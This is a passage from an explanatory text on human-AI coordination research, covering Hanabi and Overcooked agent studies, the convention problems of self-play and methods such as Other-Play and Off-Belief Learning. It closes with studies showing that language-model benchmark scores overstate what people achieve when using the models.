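Much of the dislike came from experienced players. Siu and colleagues counted the 19 people who rated their Hanabi experience at 6 or 7 out of 7 as experts, and the other ten as novices. The novices weren't all beginners, since the group included anyone who chose 5.

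Experts and novices gave SmartBot similar ratings. On five of the twelve statements, experience changed how people rated one agent relative to the other, and experts rated Other-Play worse than novices did on all five. The gap between the groups was about three quarters of a standard deviation for "The team is playing well". It was more than one standard deviation for the other four statements, which covered teamwork, comfort and how well player and agent understood each other.

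The researchers suggest that experts decide quickly because they recognise familiar situations, and that an unpredictable partner makes this knowledge useless. Their evidence is that more experienced players scored significantly higher with SmartBot but not with Other-Play. I don't find this convincing, because the correlations between experience and score were nearly the same, at 0.25 with SmartBot and 0.19 with Other-Play, although only the first was statistically significant.

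Some of the best scores in the experiment came from people playing with the agent they liked less. Three participants scored 24 out of 25 with Other-Play, one of them twice. When asked which agent they preferred, all three gave the most extreme answer possible in favour of SmartBot. Their three-game totals were 70 with Other-Play and 35 with SmartBot, 68 and 48, and 57 and 28. The participant with the highest combined total across both agents also scored more with Other-Play, by 68 to 54, but preferred SmartBot.

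Across all the games, the score was only weakly correlated with how well people thought the team had played. The correlation was about 0.28, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. The score had no significant correlation with how well they thought the agent had played.

### Eight partners and 241 people

An experiment with one agent of each kind can't show which features of an agent people respond to. Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025), in *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, looked for measures of an agent's behaviour that predict people's ratings and can be computed without human participants. Designers might use such measures as rewards in training.

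They first had a larger pool of agents play together, with 125 games per pairing, and calculated the measures from those games. They then chose eight agents that differed widely on the measures and tested them with 241 people. Five were learned agents: Other-Play, a related agent called Any-Play, and three versions of Off-Belief, which is trained to act on information from the game instead of on private conventions. The other three were rule-based: SmartBot, a simpler program called HolmesBot, and one that picked legal moves at random.

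| Agent | Average score with copies of itself | Average score with other AI agents | Action entropy | Turns spent discarding a card known to be playable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-Belief, level 4 | 24.2 | 13.5 | 2.80 | 0.0% |
| Other-Play | 23.9 | 16.4 | 2.74 | 0.1% |
| Off-Belief, level 2 | 23.4 | 14.8 | 2.82 | 0.1% |
| SmartBot | 23.3 | 10.4 | 2.73 | 0.4% |
| Any-Play | 23.1 | 16.1 | 2.65 | 0.2% |
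| Off-Belief, level 1 | 21.3 | 12.5 | 2.76 | 0.1% |
| HolmesBot | 20.7 | 6.2 | 2.56 | 0.5% |
| Random | 1.2 | 1.6 | 2.91 | 4.1% |

The score that a person and an agent reached together only weakly predicted how the person rated their teamwork. The correlation was 0.35, so a linear relationship with the score accounts for about 12 per cent (0.35²) of the variation in ratings.

Part of that correlation comes from the random agent, because people would obviously rather play with a partner that isn't acting at random. Without the random agent, the correlation falls to 0.20, so the score accounts for about 4 per cent of the variation and is a poor guide to whether a person enjoyed the partnership.

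Several other measures did as well or better, though none was a strong predictor. They included the variety of an agent's actions, how often it made moves that looked irrational, and how well it played with other AI agents.

### Variety and obvious mistakes

Entropy measures how evenly an agent spreads its turns over the available moves. If p is the share of turns on which it uses a given move, entropy is the sum of −p ln p over all the moves. An agent that used only two of Hanabi's 20 moves, half the time each, would have an entropy of ln 2 ≈ 0.69, while one that used all 20 equally often would have an entropy of ln 20 ≈ 3.00.

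The agents people played with all had entropies between 2.56 and 2.91, so even the least varied of them used a wide range of moves. The random agent had the highest entropy, because entropy doesn't measure whether a move makes sense. Among competent agents, variety may be associated with good play, but rewarding it directly would push the policy towards random moves.

A dominated move is one that leaves a player worse off than an alternative, whatever the other players do. Siu and colleagues applied the idea to one move at a time. Suppose hints have shown that I hold a red 2, and the red stack is at 1. If I discard the card, the team loses a point I could have scored immediately, whatever my partner does next. A partner who has just given me a hint about that card will probably notice.

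The researchers claim that ratings fall by 26 per cent for every one-percentage-point rise in how often an agent discards a card it knows to be playable. This is stronger evidence that people penalise visible blunders than of how much each blunder lowers a rating. The seven non-random agents made this mistake on between 0 and 0.5 per cent of their turns, so a full percentage point is twice the range they covered. The only agent beyond that range is the random one, at 4.1 per cent, and people had plenty of other reasons to dislike it. If every percentage point lowered the rating by 26 per cent of its original value, the random agent's rating would have fallen by 107 per cent, so the relationship can't be linear over the whole range.

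Such numbers can easily mislead. For example, the random agent played a card it knew would not fit on only 0.1 per cent of its turns, the lowest rate of any agent, while Other-Play did so on 1.2 per cent. Siu and colleagues think the random agent's rate was low because it lost its games so early that it rarely knew enough about a card to make the mistake.

The 241 participants make the ratings of each agent fairly precise, but the study has only eight agents. A measure taken from games between AI agents has one value per agent, so its relationship to ratings must be estimated from eight data points, or seven without the random agent. Three of those seven are from versions of Off-Belief. If people liked Off-Belief for some other reason, any measure on which its versions happen to be similar could look like the cause.

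### What the larger study changed

People don't always prefer rule-based partners to learned ones. In the follow-up to the 2021 study, the learned Off-Belief agents received some of the highest ratings. People had disliked how the learned agent played in 2021, but it was the only one in the experiment, so the researchers couldn't tell whether people disliked that agent's play or learned agents in general.

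The larger study also failed to reproduce the contrast between the original pair. This time people rated SmartBot and Other-Play about alike.

One possible explanation is that the players in the follow-up were less experienced. In 2021, 19 of 29 participants rated their experience at 6 or 7 out of 7. In the follow-up, only 93 of 241 rated their familiarity with the game at 4 or higher. The novices in 2021 rated the two agents similarly, so a group of mostly novices would probably show little or no difference.

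This is conjecture, because it relies on the smaller group from a small study to explain a difference between two studies that varied in other ways too. For example, the follow-up included a random partner, and people who had just played with it might have been more forgiving of Other-Play. If the conjecture is right, people who know the game well should still prefer SmartBot to Other-Play, and that preference should grow with experience.

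Anyone who tests a system on whoever is available needs to consider how experienced those people are. Hosea Siu pointed out to MIT Lincoln Laboratory that a navy would give a missile-defence assistant to people who have done the job for 25 years, not to trainees. Novices might find nothing wrong with a partner that experienced operators would refuse to work with.

### Asking about the partnership

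Researchers have often written their own questions about what it is like to work with an agent, which makes results hard to compare. Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork*, developed two standard questionnaires, both answered on a scale from 1 to 6.

People use the Perceived Cooperativity Scale to rate their partner's behaviour in a single stretch of work. Its 14 items draw on a theory of which qualities make someone easy to work with, such as being predictable, open to direction and clear about what they are doing. For example, people rate whether they felt that the partner "made clear what it wanted to achieve". The Teaming Perception Scale has nine items about whether the person and partner functioned as a team and how much each contributed.

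To check that the questionnaires can distinguish good partners from bad ones, the researchers had 94 students play Hanabi, two games each with another person, a rule-based agent called Piers and a learned agent called Rainbow. The average ratings were:

| What people rated | Human partner | Rule-based agent | Learned agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived cooperativity | 4.1 | 3.7 | 2.4 |
| Functioning as a team | 4.7 | 4.4 | 2.8 |
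| The partner's contribution | 4.4 | 3.9 | 2.4 |
| Their own contribution | 4.5 | 4.7 | 4.6 |

People rated the learned agent more than a standard deviation below the rule-based agent on perceived cooperativity, but rated the rule-based agent only about a quarter of a standard deviation below a human. On the overall teaming score, the difference between the human and the rule-based agent was not statistically significant.

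These results resemble those of the 2021 experiment, but the learned agent was a weak example of its kind. It had practised only with Piers, the rule-based agent in the same study. Canaan, Gao and colleagues (2020), in *Behavioral Evaluation of Hanabi Rainbow DQN Agents and Rule-Based Agents*, found that most agents of this type learn to play well only with the partners they met in training. Attig and colleagues expected the learned agent to get low ratings and chose it partly for that reason. That choice makes sense for testing a questionnaire, which should be able to detect a bad partner, but the study can't show how people would rate a better learned agent.

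After playing but before rating their partners, the students learned whether each one had been a person or a machine. This may have lowered both agents' ratings relative to the human's. It can't easily explain the much larger gap between the two agents, since the students knew both were machines.

The last row of the table shows that people rated their own contribution about the same whichever partner they had. With the learned agent, people who thought it less competent tended to rate their own contribution higher (a correlation of −0.36). Attig and colleagues suggest that people may be reporting a flattering view of how cooperative they are. They also point out that Hanabi gives players no way to stop cooperating, so their contributions may have differed little. When people checked facts with a chatbot and could choose how much effort to put in, the items about their own contribution formed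 a more consistent measure.

The researchers say later work should check whether the ratings are related to task performance. Until someone does, a high score on either questionnaire means only that the person felt they had a good partner.

### What a rating measures

A person's rating of a partner depends on the partner's behaviour, but also on what the person noticed, understood and had hoped for. In the 2026 Hanabi data, perceived cooperativity correlated more strongly with perceived competence (0.67 to 0.84) than with perceived warmth (0.43 to 0.59). A designer might conclude from these figures that people mainly want a capable partner.

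*Warmth and competence in human-agent cooperation* (2022) found that when people chose between two agents they had played with, how warm the agents seemed affected the choice more than their scores or how competent they seemed. In an analysis that accounted for all three, an increase of one standard deviation in how much warmer one agent seemed than the other tripled the odds that people preferred it, which would turn an even split into about 75 to 25. The same increase in perceived competence slightly lowered the odds, and would turn an even split into about 46 to 54.

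The two findings are compatible because participants in the two studies answered different questions. People can judge how cooperative a partner is largely by how capable it seems, and then choose to play again with the partner that seemed kinder. As in the delivery game, which question a designer asks therefore affects what the agent learns.

Siu and colleagues follow John Lee and Katrina See in defining trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. People can trust an agent more or less than its abilities justify, and a rating of 6 out of 7 doesn't show which. If the agent is poor, lower trust would be better because the person would check its work more often.

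How much people like a partner is a poor guide to its worth when they can't see what it contributed. In Hanabi, a discard that looks senseless may free up a hint that wins a point five turns later. The Lincoln Laboratory researchers reported that strange moves damaged trust the most, especially when the benefit wasn't immediately obvious. For the player who scored 70 points with Other-Play and 35 with SmartBot, preferring SmartBot meant preferring the partner that halved the score. That player could in principle have compared the totals, but had also sat through every baffling move.

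Whether that was a mistake depends on why they were playing. On a free evening, a clear and pleasant game may matter more than 35 points. If each point were a correctly diagnosed patient, the patients would want the doctor to put up with the irritating teammate. As with flattering advice about a quarrel, the person giving the rating wouldn't be the one harmed by a bad choice.

The doctor's irritation could still affect the patients. Participants in the 2021 experiment had agreed to play three games with each agent, and they finished them even when they had stopped trying to work with it. But a doctor who finds an assistant baffling can stop using it after the first strange suggestion, and patients then get no benefit from its accuracy.

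## Why do people misread a partner trained with copies of itself?

A move that baffles a person may have worked perfectly with the agent's training partner. In self-play that partner is a copy of the agent, so both learn the same habits. AlphaZero also trained with copies of itself, yet it could beat opponents it had never met. Hanabi is different because the players want the same result and can reach it in many ways, which can fail if each player chooses a different one.

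### Safe against any opponent

If a win in rock-paper-scissors scores +1 and a loss −1, a player who picks among the three shapes at random, with equal probability, averages 0 against any opponent, even one who knows the plan. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that in every finite two-player zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, each player has a strategy that guarantees at least a certain average score against any opponent.

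It follows that two optimal strategies produce the same average result even if they were trained separately. My optimal strategy guarantees me an average of at least some value v whatever you do, and yours holds me to at most v whatever I do, so I average exactly v when we both play optimally. Self-play may not find an optimal strategy in a game as large as chess, but the closer its strategy is to optimal, the less an unfamiliar opponent can exploit it.

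Cooperative games offer no such protection. Two strategies can each be perfect with a copy and worthless with each other.

### Ten levers

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a small game. Two strangers each choose one of ten levers without talking. If they choose the same lever, they score 1 for any of the first nine and 0.9 for the tenth. Otherwise they score nothing.

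An agent in self-play will happen to favour one of the levers that pay 1, and each success makes it more likely to choose that lever again. Suppose it ends up always choosing lever 4. It then scores the maximum of 1 in every game with its copy. A second training run might settle on lever 7 and also score 1, but the two agents would score 0 if they played together. Two runs will pick the same lever one time in nine, so agents from different runs score 0.11 together on average.

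Strangers do better with the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one they can both single out. Self-play doesn't train an agent to choose it, because the agent and its copy can score 1 with another lever.

The 0.9 lever is still less safe than the rock-paper-scissors strategy. If the partner picks one of the ten levers at random, choosing the 0.9 lever earns 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 on average, slightly less than the 0.1 from any other lever. It works only if the partner is also looking for the lever that stands out.

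### Private habits in Hanabi and in a kitchen

Hanabi involves many such arbitrary choices. Two copies trained together might learn to use "red" to mean "play your newest card" and "blue" to mean "discard your oldest". The reverse would work equally well, so another training run may produce that instead. A person who hears "red" will probably assume the hint is about their red card and play it.

According to a survey of published results by Siu and colleagues, SAD, an agent trained by self-play, averaged 24.0 points with copies of itself and 3.0 with partners from separate training runs. The usual measure is the score with copies, so SAD looks like an excellent player even though it was nearly useless with unfamiliar partners.

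*NestRL* (Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in Overcooked, a cooking video game that researchers have adapted to test teamwork. Two cooks had to agree on one of three recipes without talking, and each had to contribute an ingredient. Agents delivered the dish every time with the partners they had trained with, but only 18.75 per cent of the time with unfamiliar ones.

The choice of recipe can't explain all of those failures. At least a quarter of the pairings between different runs will share a recipe, no matter how nine training runs divide among three recipes. Biswas and colleagues found that agents with the same recipe often failed together too, which suggests that they had also learned private signals unrelated to the cooking.

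### Shuffling the labels

Other-Play, the method that Hu and colleagues proposed in 2020, trains an agent with a copy whose labels have a different order. In the lever game, the nine levers that pay 1 are interchangeable, so training shuffles their numbers for one of the two players before each game. The agent then learns the policy π that maximises:

average over φ of J(π, φ(π))

Here φ is a relabelling that leaves the rules and payoffs unchanged, φ(π) is the copy relabelled by φ, and J is the pair's average score.

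Suppose the policy chooses the 0.9 lever with probability q. Both players choose it with probability q². Both choose one of the other levers with probability (1 − q)², but after the shuffle they match only one time in nine. The average is:

0.9q² + (1 − q)²/9

This equals 0.9 when q is 1 and 0.11 when q is 0, and no value of q in between gives more than 0.9. Always choosing lever 4 no longer gets a perfect score, because the copy's lever 4 is usually a different lever.

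The five colours in Hanabi are interchangeable and can be arranged in 120 orders, but the ranks aren't interchangeable because every stack runs from 1 to 5. If an agent uses the hint "red" to mean "play your newest card", a copy that sees the colours shuffled will usually misunderstand, so training with such copies discourages the habit.

Other-Play assumes that the designer knows which labels are interchangeable and that the partner learned to break ties in the same way, which a person did not. Shuffling the colours also leaves some arbitrary habits in place. If two copies have learned that naming the rank 1 means "discard your oldest card", changing the colours doesn't affect that convention.

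The published scores fit this account. Other-Play scored 24.1 points with copies of itself, 22.5 with separately trained partners, and only 15.8 with people. Test conditions differed, so the exact gaps mean little. Fukushima and colleagues note that Other-Play scored higher with people than self-play agents did.

### Starting from the literal meaning

Off-Belief Learning, which Hu, Lerer and colleagues introduced in a 2021 paper of that name, addresses the problem by changing how an agent interprets its partner's moves. During training, the agent treats past moves as if a fixed policy had made them, but assumes that future moves will follow the policy it is learning. Two copies therefore can't invent a private code, because neither interprets the other's earlier hints as code.

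At level 1, the fixed policy makes random legal moves, so its hints carry almost no information beyond their literal content. Suppose the red stack shows a 1, my partner points to my only red card, and I can see no other red cards. The card could be one of nine: two 1s, two 2s, two 3s, two 4s or the 5. Only a 2 can be played, so the chance that my card is playable is 2/9, or 22 per cent, and a level-1 agent would probably wait for another hint.

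A level-2 agent interprets earlier hints as if a level-1 agent had given them. Level-1 agents have a reason to point out cards that fit, because a partner who knows enough about such a card can score by playing it. Suppose a level-1 agent names red six times as often when the card fits as when it doesn't. The odds that my card fits are then 2 × 6 to 7 × 1, or 12 to 7. That is a 63 per cent chance, so a level-2 agent might play the card at once.

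A level-3 agent treats its partner as a level-2 agent, which predicts that "red" will trigger a play and so avoids naming red when the card won't fit. If that makes the hint 30 times as likely for a card that fits, the odds that the card fits become 60 to 7, a probability of about 90 per cent. Each further level assumes that the partner follows the fixed policy of the level below. The result resembles the way a person reasons about a hint, but it develops from the hint's literal meaning rather than from an accident in training.

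Hu and colleagues showed that training from a given fixed policy leads to a single solution, so separate runs should agree. Fukushima and colleagues tested this with five separately trained level-1 agents. When these agents were paired with each other, 6.5 per cent of their plays failed, compared with 6.3 per cent when a level-1 agent was paired with its own copy.

Higher-level agents do better with copies of themselves, but their extra inferences depend on the partner reasoning to a similar depth. That may be why the level-4 agent in Siu and colleagues' follow-up did worse than the level-2 agent with other AI partners.

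### How much passes between the lines

Fukushima and colleagues devised the convention gap, which measures how far play departs from the literal content of hints. For each card played, they calculate the chance that it would fail, given only the hints and the cards in view. The gap is the average of these chances minus the share of plays that actually failed.

In one of their examples, hints have established that a card is red or blue and has a rank from 2 to 5. The red stack stands at 1 and the blue stack at 3. The partner's hand and the discard pile show one red 2, one red 3, one red 4 and one blue 3. After allowing for the cards already on the stacks, these copies remain:

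- red: one 2, one 3, one 4 and one 5
- blue: one 2, no 3s, two 4s and one 5

That makes eight possible cards. The red 2 and the two blue 4s would fit, so the play has a literal failure probability of 5/8, or 62.5 per cent. If people made many plays like this and only 10 per cent failed, the gap would be 52.5 percentage points.

The figures below cover recorded games between people, recorded games between people and three rule-based agents, and simulated games between programs. The last column uses unrounded figures.

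| Who played the card | Failures predicted | Failures observed | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person with another person | 31.4% | 5.3% | +26.2 |
| Person with an AI partner | 39.1% | 22.7% | +16.4 |
| Rule-based agent with a rule-based agent | 8.0% | 8.6% | −0.6 |
| Off-Belief, level 1, with its copy | 7.8% | 6.3% | +1.6 |
| Off-Belief, level 5, with its copy | 24.1% | 2.4% | +21.7 |

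People playing together chose cards that looked risky when judged literally, and they were nearly always right. On the same turns, the card with the lowest literal risk would have failed 15.6 per cent of the time, three times as often as the card they chose. These players used a website whose community publishes a system of conventions, so the gap might well be smaller among casual players.

The −0.6 doesn't prove that AI agents have no conventions. All seven programs in those games followed hand-written rules, and 82 per cent of their plays were certain to succeed, so no gap could appear. The level-5 agent shows that learned agents can produce a large gap.

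### Reading too much into a hint

Two of the three rule-based agents in the human games, Full and Intentional, took the person's response into account when choosing hints, while the third, Outer, did not. People chose cards of similar literal risk with all three, but 34.4 per cent of their plays failed with Outer, against 14.4 per cent with Full and 17.6 per cent with Intentional.

When people played a card straight after a hint, they failed 30.8 per cent of the time with Outer and about 8 per cent with the other agents. They seem to have taken Outer's hints as invitations to play, when often they weren't meant that way. Written rules alone therefore don't make an agent's hints easy to understand.

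People can also miss what a partner leaves unsaid. When they played cards that no hint had pointed to, 84.3 per cent of those plays failed with AI partners, compared with a literal prediction of 72.2 per cent. In pairs of people, only 22.3 per cent failed, compared with a prediction of 68.5 per cent. A possible explanation is that an AI partner tends to point out playable cards, so a card it ignores is probably unplayable, and people didn't notice this.

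The gap can't confirm these explanations. It shows that a partner's choices were related to hidden cards in some way beyond the literal content, provided the shuffle was fair and the player had no outside information. It doesn't show that the two players shared a convention, because a partner who only points out playable cards also produces a positive gap. It also doesn't measure the amount of information or the quality of play. Full had a gap of +16.9 on its own plays and failed 15.4 per cent of the time, while Intentional played almost only cards that were certain to be playable, had a gap of zero and hardly ever failed.

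Opposite errors can also cancel out in the overall gap. A level-1 Off-Belief agent with a level-5 partner had an overall gap of +0.1, but its gap was −19.5 on cards that no hint had pointed to. Two participants made 53 per cent of the human plays with AI partners, but the gap is still +14.6 when every participant counts equally.

### Practising with an imitation of people

If private habits come from training with a copy, one remedy is to train with something more like a person. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, recorded pairs of people playing Overcooked and trained a network to imitate their moves. They then trained an agent with this network as its fixed partner. The agent generally worked better with people than agents trained through self-play did.

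This method needs no theory about which lever stands out. If most people choose lever 7 because they think it is lucky, the imitation will choose it too, and the agent will learn to do the same. But designers need recordings for each task, and an imitation is unreliable in situations that the recorded players never reached.

Designers can also keep the agent close to human play by penalising it for drifting from the model that imitates people, just as RLHF penalises drift from the starting model. Suppose two hints are worth the same number of points, and people choose "red" 80 per cent of the time and "2" the rest. The policy with the best penalised score also chooses "red" 80 per cent of the time, however weak the penalty is. Many Hanabi conventions are equally good in points, so even a weak penalty can determine which one the agent learns.

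If "2" is worth 0.1 points more, the agent's choice depends on the strength of the penalty, β. With β = 0.1, the formula from the RLHF section lowers the probability of "red" to about 60 per cent, because 0.8/(0.8 + 0.2e) = 0.60. With β = 0.01, the agent nearly always chooses "2". In *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022) combined a penalty of this kind with search and reported that their Hanabi agent outscored expert players when each played with a varied group of people.

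### A crowd of partners

Other designers avoid human recordings and train the agent with many different artificial partners. Yang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner*, describe several ways to produce them:

- Fictitious Co-Play saves early, middle and final versions of agents from several self-play runs. The unfinished versions stand in for less skilled partners.
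- Maximum Entropy Population-based training adds a reward for variety among the partners, and gives the learner more practice with those it does badly with.
- GAMMA trains a network to compress recorded behaviour into a short list of numbers, then invents new partners by drawing new lists.
- GOAT searches those lists for partners that score well with their own copies and badly with the learner.

GOAT compares a partner's score with a copy of itself to its score with the learner, which keeps GOAT from choosing partners that merely sabotage the game. If a partner scores 300 with its copy and 100 with the learner, the difference is 200, so the learner can gain from practising with it. A partner that never cooks anything scores 0 with both, so the difference is 0.

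Variety alone would not solve the lever game. If nine partners each stick to a different lever that pays 1, an agent with a single turn can match only one of them, for an average of 0.11 points. Over ten turns, it can copy the partner's first choice and average a little over 9 points in total. An agent that always pulls the 0.9 lever gets nothing with these partners.

More variety in training partners can also make an agent perform worse. Li, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies*, tested agents in a kitchen where neither cook could finish a dish alone. Both methods that trained with invented partners scored worse there than ordinary training with a population. They suspect many of the invented partners were so unhelpful that the agent received too little reward to learn the job.

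### When the partner adapts as well

A person doesn't keep pulling the same lever after it has failed three times. But when both partners adapt, they can still fail to coordinate. If two cooks are following different recipes, each may switch to the other's at the same moment, leaving them still mismatched. Biswas and colleagues found that agents that succeeded about 95 per cent of the time with fixed partners succeeded between 35 and 63 per cent of the time with partners that adapted to them.

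NestRL builds up adaptation in levels, much as Off-Belief Learning builds up interpretation. Level 0 consists of hand-designed cooks that stick to their plans. Level-1 agents learn to adapt to those cooks, and a level-2 agent then trains with the level-1 agents, whose policies are now fixed. Because agents at different levels never train at the same time, they can't develop a private code together.

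The level-1 agents learned to wait, committing to a recipe after their partner in 85.5 per cent of games, while the level-2 agent learned to go first. With unfamiliar adaptive partners, this training raised NestRL's success rate from 63 to 82 per cent and also raised the success rates of all five other agent designs in the comparison.

Twenty-five people then played with NestRL and PACE, the strongest rival. They delivered the dish in 79.6 per cent of games with NestRL and 52.0 per cent with PACE. They rated NestRL more adaptive, by 4.42 to 2.56, but the difference in how proactive the two agents seemed wasn't statistically significant.

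### Guessing what the partner is doing

An agent can adapt faster if it predicts the partner's plan. Li and colleagues sorted recorded behaviour into types and trained an agent to respond to each one. During a game, the agent uses each type to predict the partner's next move and gives more weight to the types whose predictions are accurate.

Suppose two types start with equal weights, and the partner makes a move that type A gave a probability of 0.8 and type B gave 0.2. With a learning rate of 1, each weight is multiplied by the probability its type gave the move, so the weights become 0.8 and 0.2 once scaled to add up to 1. After ten such moves, A's weight is about a million times B's. If the partner then starts behaving like B, the weights will take ten moves to become equal again.

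Li and colleagues avoid this delay by sharing out a little of the total weight after each move. If the agent redistributes 10 per cent equally, neither type can fall below 0.05. In our example, B then overtakes A after two moves.

Yang and colleagues studied a kitchen in which each cook sees only the nearby squares. Their agent, PIP, continually estimates where an unseen partner is, what the partner will do in the next few steps and what it tends to do over a longer period. PIP learns to make these estimates using correct answers from a simulator, but in play it uses only its own observations.

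In one kitchen, PIP scored 249 with unfamiliar artificial partners, and GAMMA scored 163. Adding simpler prediction tasks to GAMMA reduced its score to 89, so predictions about a partner don't automatically help. The agent has to learn them without disrupting the rest of its policy, and then use them.

In *Beyond Partner Diversity*, Sheng and Paleja (2026) instead reward an agent for actions that make its teammates more likely to respond usefully. If an action raises the chance of a helpful follow-up from a teammate from 30 to 70 per cent, the agent earns 0.4 on top of the task reward. A simpler reward for handing over ingredients had backfired, because agents passed things back and forth without cooking anything.

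### When score and ratings rise together

The Hanabi experiments suggested that people's ratings have little to do with the score. In the Overcooked studies, the two often rose together. Yang and colleagues had 66 people play a two-minute game with each of three agents, in random order and without knowing which was which:

| Agent | Average score | First choice of | Overall rating out of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
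| PIP | 476.0 | 48 people | 5.27 |
| GOAT | 370.4 | 8 people | 3.18 |
| GAMMA | 355.7 | 10 people | 3.45 |

PIP also came first on the five other rating scales, including predictability and adaptability. All its advantages over the other two agents were statistically significant.

Li and colleagues recruited 119 people for three four-minute rounds, each with a different agent. Their agent scored significantly higher than the other two. People also found it more fluent to work with than the weaker of those two and trusted it more, but the paper reports neither advantage over GAMMA, the stronger one.

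These results show that people are not always indifferent to a better score. PIP's score was 28 per cent higher than GOAT's, whereas Siu and colleagues found no significant difference between their two Hanabi agents. A partner that gets in the way in a kitchen is also easy to notice, while a clever discard in Hanabi may not help until several turns later. And people in Yang and colleagues' study could see the score as they played, so it may have influenced their ratings directly.

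Even there, people rated GOAT lower than GAMMA on all six scales, although it scored slightly higher. The paper doesn't test these differences, and the two scores are too close to say which agent was better. People will probably notice and prefer a partner that is clearly better at working with them, but when two partners have similar scores, the scores don't help much in predicting which one people will like.

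The scores that rose with ratings came from games with people, whereas SAD's 24.0 came from games with its copy. Nobody could have guessed from that 24.0 what a person would think of SAD as a partner. Even when an agent scores better with people, they may not trust it as much as they trust each other. Sheng and Paleja tested their agent with 30 people, some of whom played in teams of two people and one machine. The agent scored significantly higher than at least one rival in two of the six combinations of kitchen and team size, but people trusted their machine teammates less than their human ones.

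## What do benchmark scores miss when a person uses the system?

Most benchmarks for language models test the model without a partner. The model receives a question and returns an answer, and a program marks it. Researchers who test a Hanabi agent do give it a partner, although the partner may be a copy of the agent.

One question from MMLU, a widely used set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, lists the numbers 458, 463, 547 and 559. The task is to find the one that doesn't become 500 when rounded to the nearest hundred, which is 559. In the standard format, the model gets several things that an ordinary user might not provide:

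- the full question, including the word "not"
- all the facts needed to answer it
- four options, one of which is correct
- a grader that reads the whole reply and takes the model's answer as final

A person with the same homework might type "what rounds to 500?" The model could correctly reply that every whole number from 450 to 549 does. The person would then have to check the four numbers against that range and might still choose the wrong one.

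### The same questions with people asking them

In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) measured how much this matters. They recruited 650 people online to answer questions drawn from 396 MMLU questions on maths, physics and moral judgement. Each person answered three questions alone and nine with an unnamed chatbot, which was either GPT-4o or the weaker Llama-3.1-8b. Participants had to send at least one message but could otherwise use the chatbot however they liked. They earned $5 plus ten cents for each correct answer. The published dataset has 7,336 conversations, but the results below leave out those from two pilot runs.

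The researchers also tested both models without a person, 50 times per question. In the format that many leaderboards use, the model may reply only with a letter. In the free-text format, it can answer in any form, and another model identifies which option it chose.

The letter-only scores differed from the accuracy of people using the same model by an average of 21 percentage points. The free-text scores differed by an average of 10, so changing the answer format removed about half of the difference.

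The match was worse for individual questions. If working with a person made no difference, the model's accuracy alone and the accuracy of people using it should have a correlation of 0.88 to 0.94 across questions, allowing for the limited number of people who answered each one. It was about 0.45, so the model's score alone accounts for only about 20 per cent of the variation between questions. When Chang and colleagues added people's accuracy without AI as a second predictor, the correlation rose to 0.63 at best, which leaves 60 per cent of the variation unexplained.

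The gap between the two models also shrank when people used them. In free text, GPT-4o beat Llama by an average of 25 points. The gap was 9 points when people went straight to the chatbot and 5 when they tried each question themselves first. A company choosing between an expensive model and one that runs on a phone might decide differently after seeing the smaller gaps.

### Missing details and caught mistakes

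The gap shrank partly because people working with GPT-4o did worse than the model alone on 57 per cent of questions and better on 15 per cent. People working with Llama did worse than Llama alone on 39 per cent and better on 44 per cent.

In many conversations, the model never received the benchmark question. Chang and colleagues had GPT-4o classify the conversations, and only 34 per cent followed the benchmark's pattern, in which the person passes on the question almost word for word, the model answers, and the person submits that answer. Even on questions that GPT-4o alone had answered correctly in all 50 attempts, people submitted a wrong answer in over 300 conversations. GPT-4o had given the right answer in 36 per cent of these conversations, a wrong one in 21 per cent and no clear answer in the rest. In 69 per cent of these conversations, the person's first real message was not a close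 copy of the question. People often asked something related but left out a detail needed to solve the problem.

People also caught mistakes. A model on its own answered some questions wrongly in more than 90 per cent of attempts, yet people using it sometimes got them right. In nearly half of those successes, the model gave the correct answer during the conversation, presumably because the person had asked more helpfully. In the others, the person found the answer without the model giving it. Llama made more mistakes, so its users had more to correct.

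The chatbots were still useful. People who tried a question first corrected 54 per cent of their wrong answers with the chatbot's help, and changed only 10 per cent of their right answers to wrong ones. At those rates, someone who starts with half the questions right would finish with 72 per cent right (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.54). People asking their own questions might do better than these participants, who had little reason to care about the answer beyond the ten cents.

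### Ten medical scenarios

*Nature Medicine* published a similar comparison for medical advice in February 2026. Bean, Payne and colleagues, in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, asked 1,298 UK adults to imagine having a medical problem at home. In one scenario, a student gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and agreed on the right action for each, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

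Participants chose a course of action and named the conditions they had considered. Three groups each used one model: GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly web searches or their own knowledge. Each group gave 600 responses.

When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3 per cent. For people using the same models, the figures were below 34.5 per cent and 44.2 per cent respectively.

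The control group did about as well as people with a model at choosing a course of action, and better at identifying conditions. Its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. If a third of the people with a model named one, which is odds of 1 to 2, the control group's odds would be 1.76 to 2, or a success rate of about 47 per cent.

The models were not very good at choosing a course of action even on their own, so poor advice explains much of that result. They were much better at naming conditions, and much of that ability was lost in conversation:

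| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition when given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Named a relevant condition in conversation with a person | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Chose the right course of action when given the full scenario | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

The middle row averages about 69 per cent, 26 points below the models' score when given the full scenario. Participants' final answers scored at least another 34 points lower, because people often left out a relevant condition that the model had named.

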